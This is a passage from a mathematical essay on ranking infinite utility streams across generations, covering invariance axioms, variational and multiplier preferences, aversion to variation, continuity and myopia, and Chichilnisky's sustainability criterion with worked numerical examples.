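3. That mixture is λx + (1 − λ)y with the constant λI(x) + (1 − λ)I(y) subtracted from every date. Adding the constant back gives the inequality.

For a and a′, the inequality means that I(a) + I(a′) is at most 1. Under discounted utility the sum equals 1, and at δ = 0.9 the two values are 0.526 and 0.474.

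Step 1 fails without translation invariance. Suppose a planner values a stream at its discounted utility if that is at most 1, and otherwise at the larger of 1 and the stream's lowest entry. For any θ, the streams worth at least θ form a convex set, so convexity holds. But at δ = 0.9, a + 0.5 is worth 1 and a + 1.5 is worth 1.5, while their equal mixture, a + 1, is worth only 1, less than the 1.25 that concavity requires.

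Chateauneuf and Rébillé (2004), in *Some characterizations of non-additive multi-period models*, combine these pairings in one theorem. A ranking is a monotone, continuous, convex and translation-invariant weak order with 1 ≻ 0 exactly when it has a constant equivalent that is increasing, concave and translation invariant, equals 1 for the constant stream 1, and changes by no more than the largest change in utility at any date.

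Drugeon and Ha-Huy have a version without this convexity axiom. They require that mixing two streams with the same constant stream, in the same proportions, leave their ranking unchanged. Mixing with a steady zero gives scale invariance. For translation invariance, double x and y and then mix each equally with a steady 2k, which produces x + k and y + k. The resulting I satisfies both formulas but need not be concave. (Drugeon and Ha-Huy call their axiom weak convexity, although it does not favour smooth streams.)

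One rule in this wider class values a stream at the highest level that it reaches on dates with at least 40 per cent of the discount weight. This rule satisfies both invariance axioms, but at δ = 0.9 it gives both a and a′ the value 1 and their mixture the value 1/2. Banks measure portfolio risk in much the same way with Value-at-Risk, and Hamel notes the drawback that it does not generally support diversification. A planner using the 40 per cent rule would see no loss in leaving nearly half of all generations at zero.

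### Averages over dates

A weighting p assigns each set E of dates a nonnegative weight p(E). The set of all dates has weight 1, and p is finitely additive, meaning that the union of two sets with no date in common has a weight equal to the sum of their weights. If a stream x takes finitely many levels, its average under p, written p(x), is the sum of those levels, each multiplied by the weight of the set of dates at which it occurs. For any other bounded stream, p(x) is the limit of the averages obtained by rounding every entry down to the nearest tenth, hundredth, thousandth and so on.

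Discounting at δ = 0.9 gives the even dates a total weight of 0.526. Finite additivity covers only finitely many sets at a time, so the weights of the individual dates may sum to less than 1, with the remaining weight on the tail.

A much stronger invariance axiom reduces the constant equivalent to an average under one weighting. It requires that if x ∼ y, then x + z ∼ y + z for every stream z, constant or not. The proof, for which Dong-Xuan and Bich list the axiom as invariance to individual origins of utilities, takes only a few lines:

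1. Since x ties with a steady I(x), x + z ties with I(x) + z. Since z ties with a steady I(z), I(x) + z ties with a steady I(x) + I(z). So I(x + z) = I(x) + I(z).
2. Adding x to itself repeatedly gives I(nx) = nI(x) for whole numbers n, and hence I(qx) = qI(x) for all positive fractions q. Any other positive factor is a limit of fractions, and I cannot jump, so scale invariance holds in full.
3. Let p(E) be the constant equivalent of the stream with ones on E and zeros elsewhere. By monotonicity these weights are non-negative, and by step 1 they add up. Then I(x) = p(x) for streams with finitely many levels, and by the limit on how fast I can change, for all others.

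Step 2 needs continuity. Mabrouk (2018), in *On the Extension and Decomposition of a Preorder under Translation Invariance*, proves that a complete ranking of the real numbers can put π below 0 and 0 below 1 even if adding the same number to both sides of a comparison always preserves it. Multiplying both sides of 0 ≺ 1 by π therefore reverses the comparison. This ranking is not monotone in the usual order of the numbers, and Mabrouk shows that continuity in a norm rules out such cases.

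One reason to accept invariance to constants but not to all common streams is that a common stream can smooth one of two streams and not the other. If a planner ranks streams by their lowest entry, a ties with a steady zero. Adding a′ to both turns a into a steady 1 but turns the steady zero into a′, which is still worth 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, make the same point about gambles and call the effect hedging. They add that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than one with an arbitrary gamble, so mixing with a constant is less likely to reverse their preferences.

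### One argument for three theorems

Without invariance to all common streams, one weighting is usually not enough. A planner with a concave, translation-invariant I can still be described as consulting weightings, but as choosing among them separately for each stream:

I(x) = the minimum over all weightings p of p(x) + c(p).

The penalty c(p) has a minimum of zero and can be infinite. The planner takes a weighting p seriously if its penalty is low and excludes it if its penalty is infinite. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, proved this theorem for gambles, with states of the world in place of dates.

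The proof uses supporting hyperplanes. A concave curve lies on or below its tangent at every point, and a concave, continuous function on streams has the same property. For each stream x there is a linear function L such that

I(y) ≤ I(x) + L(y − x) for every stream y.

L is always an average under some weighting. When y = x + 1, the left side is I(x) + 1, so the value L gives a steady 1 is at least 1. Taking y = x − 1 shows that this value is also at most 1, so it is exactly 1. By monotonicity, adding a non-negative stream z to x cannot lower I, so L(z) cannot be negative. Therefore, L(z) = p(z) for some weighting p.

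For each weighting q, let c(q) be the least upper bound of I(y) − q(y) over all streams y. Then I(x) ≤ q(x) + c(q) for every q. For the weighting p that supports I at x, the inequality for L implies that I(y) − p(y) is highest at y = x, so c(p) = I(x) − p(x), or I(x) = p(x) + c(p). Hence I(x) is the minimum of q(x) + c(q) over all weightings q, attained at p, which proves the theorem.

Scale invariance simplifies the cost. Doubling y doubles I(y) − q(y), so if this difference is positive for any stream at all, it has no upper bound. Every weighting then costs either nothing or infinity. Let C be the set of weightings that cost nothing. The formula becomes

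I(x) = the minimum over all p in C of p(x),

which is Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem. Their proof also uses a hyperplane, but it separates two convex sets, one of which consists of everything with a value above 1. If the ranking also survives the addition of any common stream, then I(−y) = −I(y). For a weighting p in C, neither I(y) − p(y) nor its negative can be positive, so I(y) = p(y) for every stream, and C contains a single weighting.

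Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted to explain an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B contains 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by naming the colour of a drawn ball tend to prefer urn A whichever colour they name. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this, since both black and red would need a probability below one half. A person who considers several probabilities and judges each bet by the worst of them prefers urn A.

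Odd and even dates can serve as the two colours. Suppose a planner considers every weighting that gives the even dates a total weight between 0.4 and 0.6, with the usual discounting within the even dates and within the odd dates. Then a and a′ are each worth 0.4, while their equal mixture is worth 0.5.

The planner's choices determine the set C uniquely if C is closed and convex. They also determine the general cost uniquely, under mild regularity conditions, when utility levels are unlimited. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, study the case where utility levels are limited. If all levels lie between 0 and 1, a weighting with cost 1 cannot lower the minimum, because no stream is worth more than 1. Raising its cost to 5 or to infinity therefore changes no choice. All the costs that fit the same preferences lie between a lowest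 and a highest one, so an observer who knows only the choices should be careful about reading a cost as the planner's degree of confidence.

### Separating the axioms

One rule satisfies translation invariance and convexity but not scale invariance:

I(x) = −log[(1 − δ)(exp(−x₀) + δ exp(−x₁) + δ² exp(−x₂) + …)].

Adding k to the utility at every date multiplies each exponential by exp(−k), which raises the stream's value by k. The rule is also concave. At δ = 0.9, the dates with a one in a have weight 0.526, and the rest have weight 0.474. The average of the exponentials is 0.526 × 0.368 + 0.474 = 0.667, so a has a value of about 0.40. Its double, (2, 0, 2, 0, …), has a value of about 0.61, well below 0.81, which is twice the value of a. However large the utilities at the even dates become, the stream's value stays below −log(0.474), or about 0.747.

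The shortfall comes from the cost function c(q), which for this rule is the relative entropy of q with respect to the discount weights, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another. The worst weighting for a reduces the weight of the even dates from 0.53 to 0.29. The average is then 0.29 and the cost is 0.11, which add up to 0.40. When the utility at the even dates doubles, taking weight off them lowers the average by twice as much, but the cost of a given change stays the same. The worst weighting therefore reduces their weight further, to 0.13.

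Economists call this family of rules multiplier preferences. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced them to describe decision makers who distrust their own model. Strzalecki's *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* gives axioms that characterise them and a way to measure their parameters from choices.

The table compares the rule with four others at δ = 0.9. The geometric mean applies only to streams without negative entries. It is the exponential of the discounted average of log xₜ, or zero if any entry is zero.

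| Rule | Value of a | Adding a constant | Scaling | Convexity | Adding any common stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted utility | 0.526 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest entry | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minus log of average exp(−x) | 0.40 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Level reached on 40% of the weight | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Geometric mean | 0 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### Aversion to change from one date to the next

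Convexity makes a planner averse to unevenness, but the planner may still not care about the order of good and bad dates. Gilboa (1989), in *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions*, considers someone who does care about order. Each of four periods has a high payoff H or a low payoff L, and every change between them makes this person worse off, perhaps because it is hard to adjust to a new standard of living. The person is indifferent between (H, H, L, L) and (L, L, H, H), and prefers both to (H, L, H, L) and (L, H, L, H).

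No sum of separate values for each period can represent these preferences. The streams (H, H, L, L) and (L, H, L, H) differ only in periods 1 and 4, so preferring the first means that H is better in period 1 than in period 4. But (L, L, H, H) and (H, L, H, L) also differ only in these periods, and preferring (L, L, H, H) means that H is better in period 4.

These preferences violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a decision maker ignores the states in which two gambles pay the same. Gilboa finds the principle almost unobjectionable for gambles, at least at first sight, because payoffs in states that do not occur never affect anyone. In a stream, however, a payoff in period 2 can affect how someone experiences period 3. Gilboa therefore keeps the principle for changes within an interval of dates only if the streams being compared all have the same level just before the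 interval and just after it.

With some further axioms, this weaker principle leads to the formula

I(x) = the sum over t of pₜxₜ + vₜ|xₜ − xₜ₋₁|,

where pₜ is the weight of date t and vₜ is a bonus or penalty for change, with v₀ = 0. Under strong Pareto, the planner dislikes variation exactly when every later vₜ is negative. To keep the rule monotone, pₜ must be at least as large as |vₜ| + |vₜ₊₁|. Otherwise, raising the level at one date could cost more in variation than it gained.

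Suppose the weights are discount weights with δ = 0.9, and each change is penalised by 30 per cent of the weight on its date. The stream a changes at every date after the first, so its value falls by 0.27 to 0.256. The stream b, which has ten zeros followed by ones for ever, changes only once, so its value falls from 0.349 to 0.338. Plain discounting ranks a above b, but aversion to variation reverses the order.

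If every vₜ is negative, Gilboa's formula is also a minimum over weightings. Moving a weight of |vₜ| from the better to the worse of dates t − 1 and t lowers the average by |vₜ| times the gap between them, which is the penalty. The condition for monotonicity ensures that no date's weight becomes negative, even when some of it moves to both neighbours. So the rule satisfies translation invariance, scale invariance and convexity, and fails only invariance to arbitrary common streams. In an example of Gilboa's, the person prefers (20, 20, 0, 0) to (20, 0, 20, 0). Adding (−20, 0, 0, 20) to both gives (0, 20, 0, 20) and (0, 0, 20, 20), and the person now prefers the second.

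Gilboa's formula is a special case of a Choquet integral, an average in which the weights of two disjoint sets of dates need not sum to the weight of their union. A capacity m assigns each set of dates a weight that never falls as the set grows, with weight 0 for the empty set and 1 for all dates. If a stream's levels lie between 0 and 1, its Choquet integral is the integral, over thresholds s from 0 to 1, of the capacity of the set of dates at which the stream exceeds s. In the example with penalties, the even dates have capacity 0.256 and the odd dates 0.204. These sum to 0.46, which is 0.54 less than the capacity of all dates, and 0.54 is the total the planner deducts from a and a′ for their changes from date to date.

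The integral is again a minimum over weightings whenever m(E ∪ F) + m(E ∩ F) is at least m(E) + m(F) for all sets E and F. These weightings form the core of m, the set of all weightings that give every set at least as much weight as m does. *G-continuity, impatience and myopia for Choquet multi-period utilities* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2013) connects impatience with properties of this core.

Aversion to variation can create gains from cooperation. Suppose two identical people repeatedly play a game in which one always wins what the other loses. If both value their payoffs by the same weighted average, no agreement can benefit both. With the penalties above, a player whose payoffs run 1, −1, 1, −1, … values them at about −0.49, and the opponent, whose payoffs run −1, 1, −1, 1, …, values them at about −0.59, so both would prefer a steady payoff of zero.

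One could object that the utilities themselves should include the pain of adjustment. Gilboa replies that this would hide the particular form of the preferences. The objection is stronger for a planner, because xₜ is supposed to include everything that affects well-being at date t. If people at date 3 suffer because they remember date 2, x₃ should already be lower, and a further penalty would count the suffering twice. If each date is a separate generation, there may be no one who experiences the change. Gilboa's formula is therefore most convincing for one person's life, when the entries measure something like living standards.

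### Comparing utility across generations

Chambers and Echenique introduced the invariance axioms for utility streams across generations and named them after the features of the utility scale that they treat as arbitrary. Translation invariance makes the common zero point arbitrary, and scale invariance makes the common unit arbitrary. Under both, a planner can still say that generation 3 is worse off than generation 40, or that it would gain more from some policy. Invariance to any common stream is much stronger. It allows each generation its own zero point, so the planner can still compare generations' gains but not their utility levels.

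That axiom leads to fixed weights because a planner who cannot tell which generation is worse off cannot give it priority. Anyone who wants to favour the worst-off generation must therefore believe that utility levels are comparable across generations and reject the axiom.

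## Continuity and the weight of the distant future

A planner who accepts invariance to any common stream averages utility under a single weighting. This weighting need not resemble discounting, because some or all of its weight can lie in the tail, beyond every particular date. How much weight the tail may have depends on which form of continuity the planner accepts. Continuity therefore affects how much later generations count, as well as whether constant equivalents exist.

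### Splitting a weighting in two

Let pₜ be the weight that a weighting p gives to date t alone. Any finite set of dates has a total weight of at most 1, so the numbers pₜ have a sum s that is also at most 1. If s is less than 1, the average splits into two parts:

p(x) = (p₀x₀ + p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …) + (1 − s)q(x),

where q is a purely finitely additive weighting, one that gives every single date weight zero.

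We find q by taking the weight of each set of dates and subtracting the weights of its individual dates. The difference cannot be negative, because a set weighs at least as much as any finite collection of its members. It is additive across disjoint sets, zero for single dates, and 1 − s for the set of all dates. Dividing by 1 − s gives q. The split is unique because p determines every pₜ. Yosida and Hewitt (1952), in *Finitely additive measures*, proved the general theorem for bounded, finitely additive functions on sets, and Traynor (1972), in *A General Hewitt-Yosida Decomposition*, extended it to functions whose values are vectors.

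Changing finitely many entries of a stream does not change its value under q. If a stream converges, its value under q is its limit, because all but finitely many entries are as close to the limit as we like. So b, which is ten zeros followed by all ones, has the value 1, and c = (1, 0, 0, …) has the value 0. The value of a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) depends on q and can be anything from 0 to 1. For example, a free ultrafilter defines a weighting that gives 1 to the sets in the ultrafilter and 0 to all others. Under this weighting, a is worth 1 if the set of even dates is in the ultrafilter and 0 otherwise.

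### What monotone continuity rules out

Suppose x is strictly better than a steady θ. Take a sequence of sets of dates in which each set contains the next and no date belongs to all of them, such as the dates from n onwards for n = 0, 1, 2, .... For any level k, however low, monotone continuity requires x to remain strictly better than θ after it is lowered to k on the nth set, once n is large enough.

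Monotone continuity removes the tail part of a weighting. Lowering a steady 1 to 0 from date n onwards reduces its value to 1 minus the weight of those dates. That weight is at least 1 − s, because the tail part gives no weight to the n earlier dates, so the reduced value is at most s. Monotone continuity requires this value to exceed any θ below 1 once n is large enough, so s must be 1. The weighting is then countably additive, meaning that the weight of any set of dates is the sum of the weights of its members. Decision theorists use the same axiom to make probabilities countably additive, as in *Discounted Subjective Expected Utility in Continuous Time* (2024).

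The axiom has the same effect on a planner who takes a minimum over many weightings with penalties. Suppose one of these weightings has a tail part of 0.1 and a penalty of 5. If a steady 1 drops to −100 from date n onwards, the average under this weighting is at most −9.1, and adding the penalty gives at most −4.1. The planner therefore ranks the stream below a steady 0.99 however late the drop comes, which violates monotone continuity. To satisfy the axiom, the planner must give every weighting with a tail part an infinite penalty. This holds only if utility levels can fall very low, because with limited levels a large finite penalty has the same effect as an infinite one.

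The axiom is easy to accept for uncertain events, since an event that shrinks to nothing should become ever less likely, but it is a strong ethical claim when applied to dates. It implies that a permanent catastrophe of any severity stops mattering if it starts late enough. At δ = 0.99, a stream that gives everyone 1 until date 1,146 and −1,000 forever after is still better than a steady 0.99. Dong-Xuan and Bich identify monotone continuity as the reason their discounting criterion cannot treat dates equally. When they drop it, the planner can also use Banach limits, which are purely finitely additive.

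### When two streams are close

A topology specifies which streams count as near one another. A ranking is continuous in a topology if a strict preference between two streams survives every sufficiently small change to either of them. The same changes are small in all the usual topologies when there are finitely many dates, but with infinitely many, a change in the tail can be small in one topology and not in another. Continuity therefore "also reflects a value judgement", as Svensson puts it in a phrase quoted in *Future-blindness and the product topology* (Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo, 2026).

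The sup norm requires two streams to be close at every date at once. The product topology, which corresponds to date-by-date convergence, requires closeness only at some finite set of dates. The Mackey topology, which economists often use for infinite horizons, lies between the two. It measures closeness by multiplying the gap between two streams at each date t by a number aₜ, with aₜ shrinking to zero as t grows, and taking the largest result. Streams converge if this largest weighted gap goes to zero for every such choice of multipliers.

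A sequence of streams therefore converges in the Mackey topology exactly when it converges at every date and all its streams lie within common bounds. If the gaps grew without bound at later and later dates, some multipliers would shrink slowly enough to keep the weighted gaps large. The table shows which sequences converge to a stream of zeros as n grows.

| Streams in the sequence | Sup norm | Mackey | Product |
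|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n at every date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 before date n, then 1 for ever | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0 before date n, then 2ⁿ for ever | No | No | Yes |

A continuous ranking must respect more comparisons when more sequences converge, so product continuity is a stronger requirement than sup-norm continuity. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (2019) also makes this point, although it uses a looser idea of closeness.

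The effect is clearest for planners who average utility under one weighting:

- Every weighting is continuous in the sup norm, since an average never changes by more than the largest change at any date.
- Mackey continuity excludes tail parts. The streams in the second row of the table converge to zero, so their values, which are the weights of the dates from n onwards, must converge to zero too. What remains is a list of weights on individual dates that sum to 1, and every such list is Mackey-continuous.
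- Product continuity allows positive weight on only finitely many dates. If infinitely many dates had positive weight, we could take each of them in turn and form a stream with 1/pₜ at that date and zero elsewhere. Each of these streams has value 1, yet together they converge to zero at every date.

Preferences that are continuous in the sup norm can be patient but need not be. Discounted utility is continuous in this norm, and so are purely finitely additive weightings, which give no weight to the present. *Hyperopic topologies on l∞* studies consumers who value only the long run and identifies the largest locally convex topology that produces them.

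### Myopia

According to Raut's *Myopic Topologies on General Commodity Spaces* (1986), Koopmans was the first to show that the choice of topology restricts how continuous preferences treat time. In *Myopic Economic Agents* (1978, published in *Econometrica* in 1981), Brown and Lewis started from myopic behaviour and looked for the topology that matches it. A preference is myopic if, whenever x ≻ y, adding any stream z to y from date n onwards leaves x strictly better for all large n. An improvement that starts late enough, even a permanent one, therefore never reverses a strict preference.

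They prove that the Mackey topology is the finest locally convex topology in which every continuous preference is myopic. A finer topology makes more distinctions between streams, so more preferences are continuous in it. A locally convex topology measures closeness with seminorms, functions that assign each stream a size. Each seminorm defines a continuous preference for larger streams. If that preference is myopic, then every stream of positive size, however small, is better than the tail of z once the tail starts late enough. The size of the tail must therefore shrink to zero as its start moves later. This rules out the sup norm, under which a constant stream of 1s starting at date n has size 1 for every n.

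Economists care about this result because it bears on whether markets have equilibria. In 1972 Bewley proved that competitive equilibria exist with infinitely many dates if preferences are Mackey-continuous, and in 1985 Aloisio Araujo showed that they may not exist without this condition. Raut extended Araujo's result to settings with uncertainty, using an economy of two people. In a version without uncertainty, each person owns one unit of a good at every date. One discounts the future, while the other values consumption by a purely finitely additive weighting.

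At any single date, the patient person loses nothing by giving the good to the impatient person, who gains from it. An efficient allocation must therefore give the impatient person everything at every date. But this leaves the patient person with a value of 0, when keeping the original goods would have given a value of 1, so no allocation is both efficient and acceptable to both people.

The example is a good reason to assume myopia in a model of trade, but it gives a planner little reason to be myopic, because whether a market equilibrium exists has no bearing on how much the welfare of later generations matters.

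### Future-blindness and growing rewards

Andrade and colleagues study two more extreme attitudes. A preference is N-blind if any two streams that agree up to date N tie. A preference is eventually blind if x ≻ y survives sufficiently distant improvements to y, even when they grow as they move into the future. Formally, for any streams z₀, z₁, z₂, …, x must remain strictly better for all large n when zₙ is added to y from date n onwards. Myopia is the special case in which every zₙ is the same stream.

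Andrade and colleagues prove that the product topology is the finest locally convex topology in which every continuous preference is eventually blind. Economists had used product continuity since the work of Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari in 1970, partly because budget sets are compact in the product topology, which guarantees that a continuous preference has a best element. Assuming product continuity therefore also means assuming eventual blindness. A single preference can, however, be eventually blind without being product continuous. The lexicographic order is eventually blind, because the first date at which two streams differ settles their ranking, but it fails even scalar continuity, which is why only constant streams have constant equivalents under it.

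Discounted utility is myopic but not eventually blind. At δ = 0.9, a steady level that starts at date n is worth 0.9ⁿ times that level, so a steady 1/0.9ⁿ is worth 1 whatever n is. A steady level of about 194 starting at date 50 is as good as a steady 1 starting now, and so is a steady level of about 37,649 starting at date 100. As n grows, these streams converge to zero at every date, but their value stays at 1. Discounted utility is therefore not product-continuous on the set of all bounded streams. The example works because the streams have no common bound, although each one is bounded.

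The problem disappears when all streams share a common bound M. If no level exceeds M in absolute value, everything from date n onwards contributes at most Mδⁿ to a stream's value, so streams that are close at enough early dates have close values, whatever happens later. Andrade and colleagues give the example of income xₜ with utility xₜ/(1 + |xₜ|), which lies between −1 and 1. The sum of these utilities with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is product-continuous and eventually blind.

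The distinction between myopia and eventual blindness matters only if there is no limit to how well off later generations could be. If the Earth's resources impose a common bound on utility, as in Bewley's argument, no reward can keep growing as fast as discounting shrinks it. A planner who discounts will then keep any strict preference regardless of what happens in the distant future.

### Measuring the weight of the tail

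Without an average under one weighting, there may be no single number for the weight of the tail. Drugeon and Ha-Huy consider rankings that satisfy translation and scale invariance and define two coefficients, one for remote gains and one for remote losses:

χ₊ = the limit of I(0, …, 0, 1, 1, 1, …),

χ₋ = the limit of −I(0, …, 0, −1, −1, −1, …),

where the zeros last longer and longer. Both coefficients are 0 under discounted utility. Under a single weighting, both equal its tail weight, 1 − s. Both are 1 if the planner values a stream by its lower limit, the lowest level to which it keeps returning or coming ever closer.

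The coefficients can differ if the planner is cautious. Suppose the planner considers every mixture of discounting with a tail weighting in which the tail has between 20 and 60 per cent of the weight, and values each stream by the mixture that gives it the lowest value. A remote gain then counts for 0.2 and a remote loss for 0.6. Convexity and translation invariance together make I concave, so the values of a stream and its negative add up to at most zero. Applying this to the two limits gives χ₊ ≤ χ₋, so a remote gain never counts for more than a remote loss of the same size.

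One might expect that if both coefficients are zero, the tail has no influence. Drugeon and Ha-Huy refute this with the rule

I(x) = min{A(x), max{B(x), lower limit of x}},

where A and B are two different weighted averages over individual dates. They interpret it as the choice of a planner who looks after the worse off of two people. One person is thoroughly myopic, while the other takes the better of a near-term average and the long-run floor.

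Let A be discounted utility at δ = 0.5 and B discounted utility at δ = 0.9. A gain of 1 from date n onwards raises the value by only 0.5ⁿ, because A caps it, and a loss of 1 from date n onwards lowers it by only 0.9ⁿ. Both amounts tend to zero as n grows, so both coefficients are zero. For c = (1, 0, 0, …), A is 0.5, B is 0.1 and the lower limit is 0, so the value is 0.1. If we raise every entry from date n onwards to 0.3, the lower limit becomes 0.3, and for large n the value is also 0.3, however late the improvement starts.

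The coefficients don't show this effect because they measure the tail's influence only after a run of zeros, where A is close to zero. After a good start, A is high enough for the tail to matter. The effect does show up as a violation of monotone continuity. The stream with 1 at date 0, ten zeros, and 0.3 for ever after is worth 0.3. If we replace the 0.3s with zeros from some later date onwards, its value drops below 0.2, however late that date is.

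Conversely, both coefficients can be 1 even when the near future matters for streams that never settle down. This happens if the planner uses min{upper limit of x, max{B(x), lower limit of x}}, where the upper limit is the highest level to which a stream keeps returning. The stream a is then worth 0.526, and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) is worth 0.474.

### Separating the near and distant future

Drugeon and Ha-Huy add two axioms to exclude such interactions. Their distant-future axiom compares the tail of a stream with a constant tail. Once the tails start late enough, the same tail must be at least as good as the other after every beginning, up to an arbitrarily small margin. Their close-future axiom reverses the roles of beginning and tail, so the ranking of a long beginning against a constant beginning must not depend on what follows.

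The rule with A and B satisfies the distant-future axiom but violates the close-future one. If zeros follow, a stream that begins like c has value 0.1, which is worse than the 0.2 of a stream that begins with a steady 0.2. If a steady 0.3 follows instead, the ranking reverses, because the first stream's value rises to 0.3 while the second's stays at 0.2.

With both axioms, the constant equivalent splits into a near-future value N(x), which ignores what happens in the tail, and a distant-future value F(x), which ignores any finite number of dates:

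I(x) = (1 − χ)N(x) + χF(x).

The weight χ is χ₊ if the distant future is better than the near future, and χ₋ if it is worse. If χ₊ is smaller than χ₋, the planner in effect tries every weight between them and keeps the lowest result. If χ₊ is larger, the planner keeps the highest result, which Drugeon and Ha-Huy describe as optimism. By the argument about concavity, such a planner violates convexity.

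The cautious planner, with χ₊ = 0.2 and χ₋ = 0.6, measures the near future by discounted utility at δ = 0.9 (N) and the distant future by the lower limit (F). By these measures, the distant future of b is better than its near future, so it gets a weight of 0.2 and b is worth 0.479. The distant future of a is worse than its near future, so it gets a weight of 0.6 and a is worth 0.211. The planner therefore ranks b above a, while discounting alone would rank a first.

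A further axiom makes the weight constant, so that χ₊ = χ₋. It requires that rankings stay the same when streams are mixed with a constant, or with a stream that has one level up to a late date and another from then on. This rules out an asymmetry between remote gains and losses, which we may want if we think that ruining the distant future is worse than failing to improve it by the same amount. N and F can still be non-linear; for instance, N can be a worst case over discount rates and F a lower limit.

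### Chichilnisky's criterion

Chichilnisky (1996) had already proposed a fixed combination of the two parts in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*. Utility levels in her model lie between 0 and 1, and two axioms exclude rankings that neglect either the present or the distant future.

A ranking is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever x ≻ y, there is a date after which no changes to the two streams can stop x from being strictly better. Discounted utility is an example. If x is better than y by 0.01 at δ = 0.9, changing both streams from date 51 onwards alters the difference by at most 2 × 0.9⁵¹, or about 0.0093, so x stays better. A ranking is a dictatorship of the future if changes to finitely many dates never affect a strict preference. Rankings by long-run average or lower limit are examples. Chichilnisky calls a ranking sustainable if it is complete, has a numerical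 representation, satisfies strong Pareto, and is neither kind of dictatorship.

For sup-norm continuous rankings that average utility, the possible forms follow from the Yosida–Hewitt decomposition. Strong Pareto gives every individual date a positive weight, and excluding a dictatorship of the present makes the tail part positive. With discount weights for the individual dates and a share α for the tail, the criterion is

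I(x) = (1 − α)(1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …) + αq(x).

The second axiom is redundant here because strong Pareto already prevents a dictatorship of the future, as Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky (1999) note in a corollary in *Intergenerational Choice*. Drugeon and Ha-Huy say that, for linear rankings, the two non-dictatorship axioms are equivalent to their own pair of axioms. That cannot be right, because discounted utility satisfies both of their axioms (every late tail falls within the small margin) but is a dictatorship of the present.

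With equal shares and δ = 0.9, the criterion gives the test streams these values:

| Stream | Discounted part | Tail part | Value with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) | 0.526 | between 0 and 1 | between 0.263 and 0.763 |
| b = ten zeros, then ones for ever | 0.349 | 1 | 0.674 |
| c = (1, 0, 0, …) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The value of b is nearly twice what discounting gives. If q puts half its weight on the even dates, a is worth 0.513 and the order is b ≻ a ≻ c. If q puts more than about 0.82 of its weight there, a ranks above b. Chichilnisky defines the tail part as the limit of the stream and uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to extend it to streams without a limit. The theorem guarantees that an extension exists without specifying one. Finite anonymity still fails, as it does under discounting.

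The criterion can reverse the ranking of the two forest plans. The destructive plan is worth 0.302 under discounting but has a tail value of 0, so the sustainable plan, worth 0.25, is better if the tail's share is more than about 17 per cent. In a similar example of Chichilnisky's, a society must limit its cutting in each of the first N periods or the trees die out. For any given discount rate, there is some N for which discounting ranks extinction higher, whereas a large enough tail share ranks preserving the trees higher.

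A positive tail share does not protect everyone in the distant future. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky consider a criterion whose tail part depends only on utilities at even dates. In their example, odd numbers stand for generations that live after a meteorite strike, and even numbers for generations that live if there is no strike. The criterion satisfies both axioms but gives no weight to long-run welfare in the world where the meteorite strikes.

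No tail weighting can avoid this for every infinite group. There is an uncountable family of infinite sets of dates, any two of which share only finitely many dates. (Label the dates with the rational numbers, and for each real number choose a sequence of rationals that converges to it.) Since q ignores finite overlaps, the weights of these sets add up as if they were disjoint. For each positive integer n, at most n of them can have a weight of at least 1/n, so only countably many have positive weight. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky respond by protecting only groups that a common history connects, such as all the consequences of a particular event. This restriction is sensible, since few people would object if a criterion neglected the generations born in prime-numbered years.

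### Plans that are always worth postponing

A more practical objection is that a best plan may not exist. Asheim and Ekeland show this in *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game* (2014), using Ramsey's growth model, in which a society divides its output between consumption and adding to a stock of capital or a natural resource. The discounted part of the criterion favours one path, and the tail part favours building up a larger stock. The society can follow the discounted path for a long time and build up the stock later. Waiting longer improves the discounted part without affecting the tail part.

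Suppose a society has utility 0.5 at every date until it begins a reform, which brings ten dates at 0 and then 0.6 for ever. With equal shares and δ = 0.9, starting the reform at date n has value 0.55 − 0.145 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.405 for an immediate reform and 0.532 for a reform at date 20, and it rises towards 0.55 without reaching it as n grows. If the reform never comes, the value is 0.5. It is therefore always better to delay the reform by one more date, but never reforming is worse than reforming after a long wait.

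A planner could settle for a plan that is nearly the best, but would not carry it out. The criterion still ranks every pair of plans, and a reform at date 30 comes within 0.01 of the upper limit. When date 30 arrives, however, the discounted part gives the next few dates as much weight as it once gave the first few, while the tail's share is unchanged, so waiting again seems better. If each planner is free to reconsider, the reform never happens, which is the outcome the tail part was supposed to prevent.

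The objection has less force when postponement is impossible. In Chichilnisky's example of the trees, a society that does not limit its cutting in the first N periods cannot make up for it later. An optimum can also exist when a society lives off a fixed stock that cannot renew itself, but this case is less encouraging. Chichilnisky reports Geoffrey Heal's result that the solution is then the same as under discounting, because the highest consumption level that can last for ever is zero. If people also value the remaining stock itself, the best plan leaves some of it unused. Chichilnisky (2009) later gave an existence theorem for optimising under the criterion. Drugeon and Ha-Huy see little hope that their non-linear version would do better in general.

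Asheim and Ekeland accept that there is no optimum and treat the generations as players in a game. Each generation has Chichilnisky's preferences and chooses its consumption based on the current stock, knowing that later generations will do the same. They look for equilibria, in which no generation gains by changing its strategy. If the initial stock is small, the outcome is the same as under discounted utility, so the tail's share has no effect. If the stock is large, as with an abundant natural resource, the tail's share can lead to more conservation than discounting would.

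Asheim and Ekeland find this pattern attractive because it helps future generations who would be worse off than the present one, without requiring a poor generation to save heavily for richer successors. However, it also means the tail's share protects the distant future only in some circumstances, even though the criterion always gives the tail the same weight.

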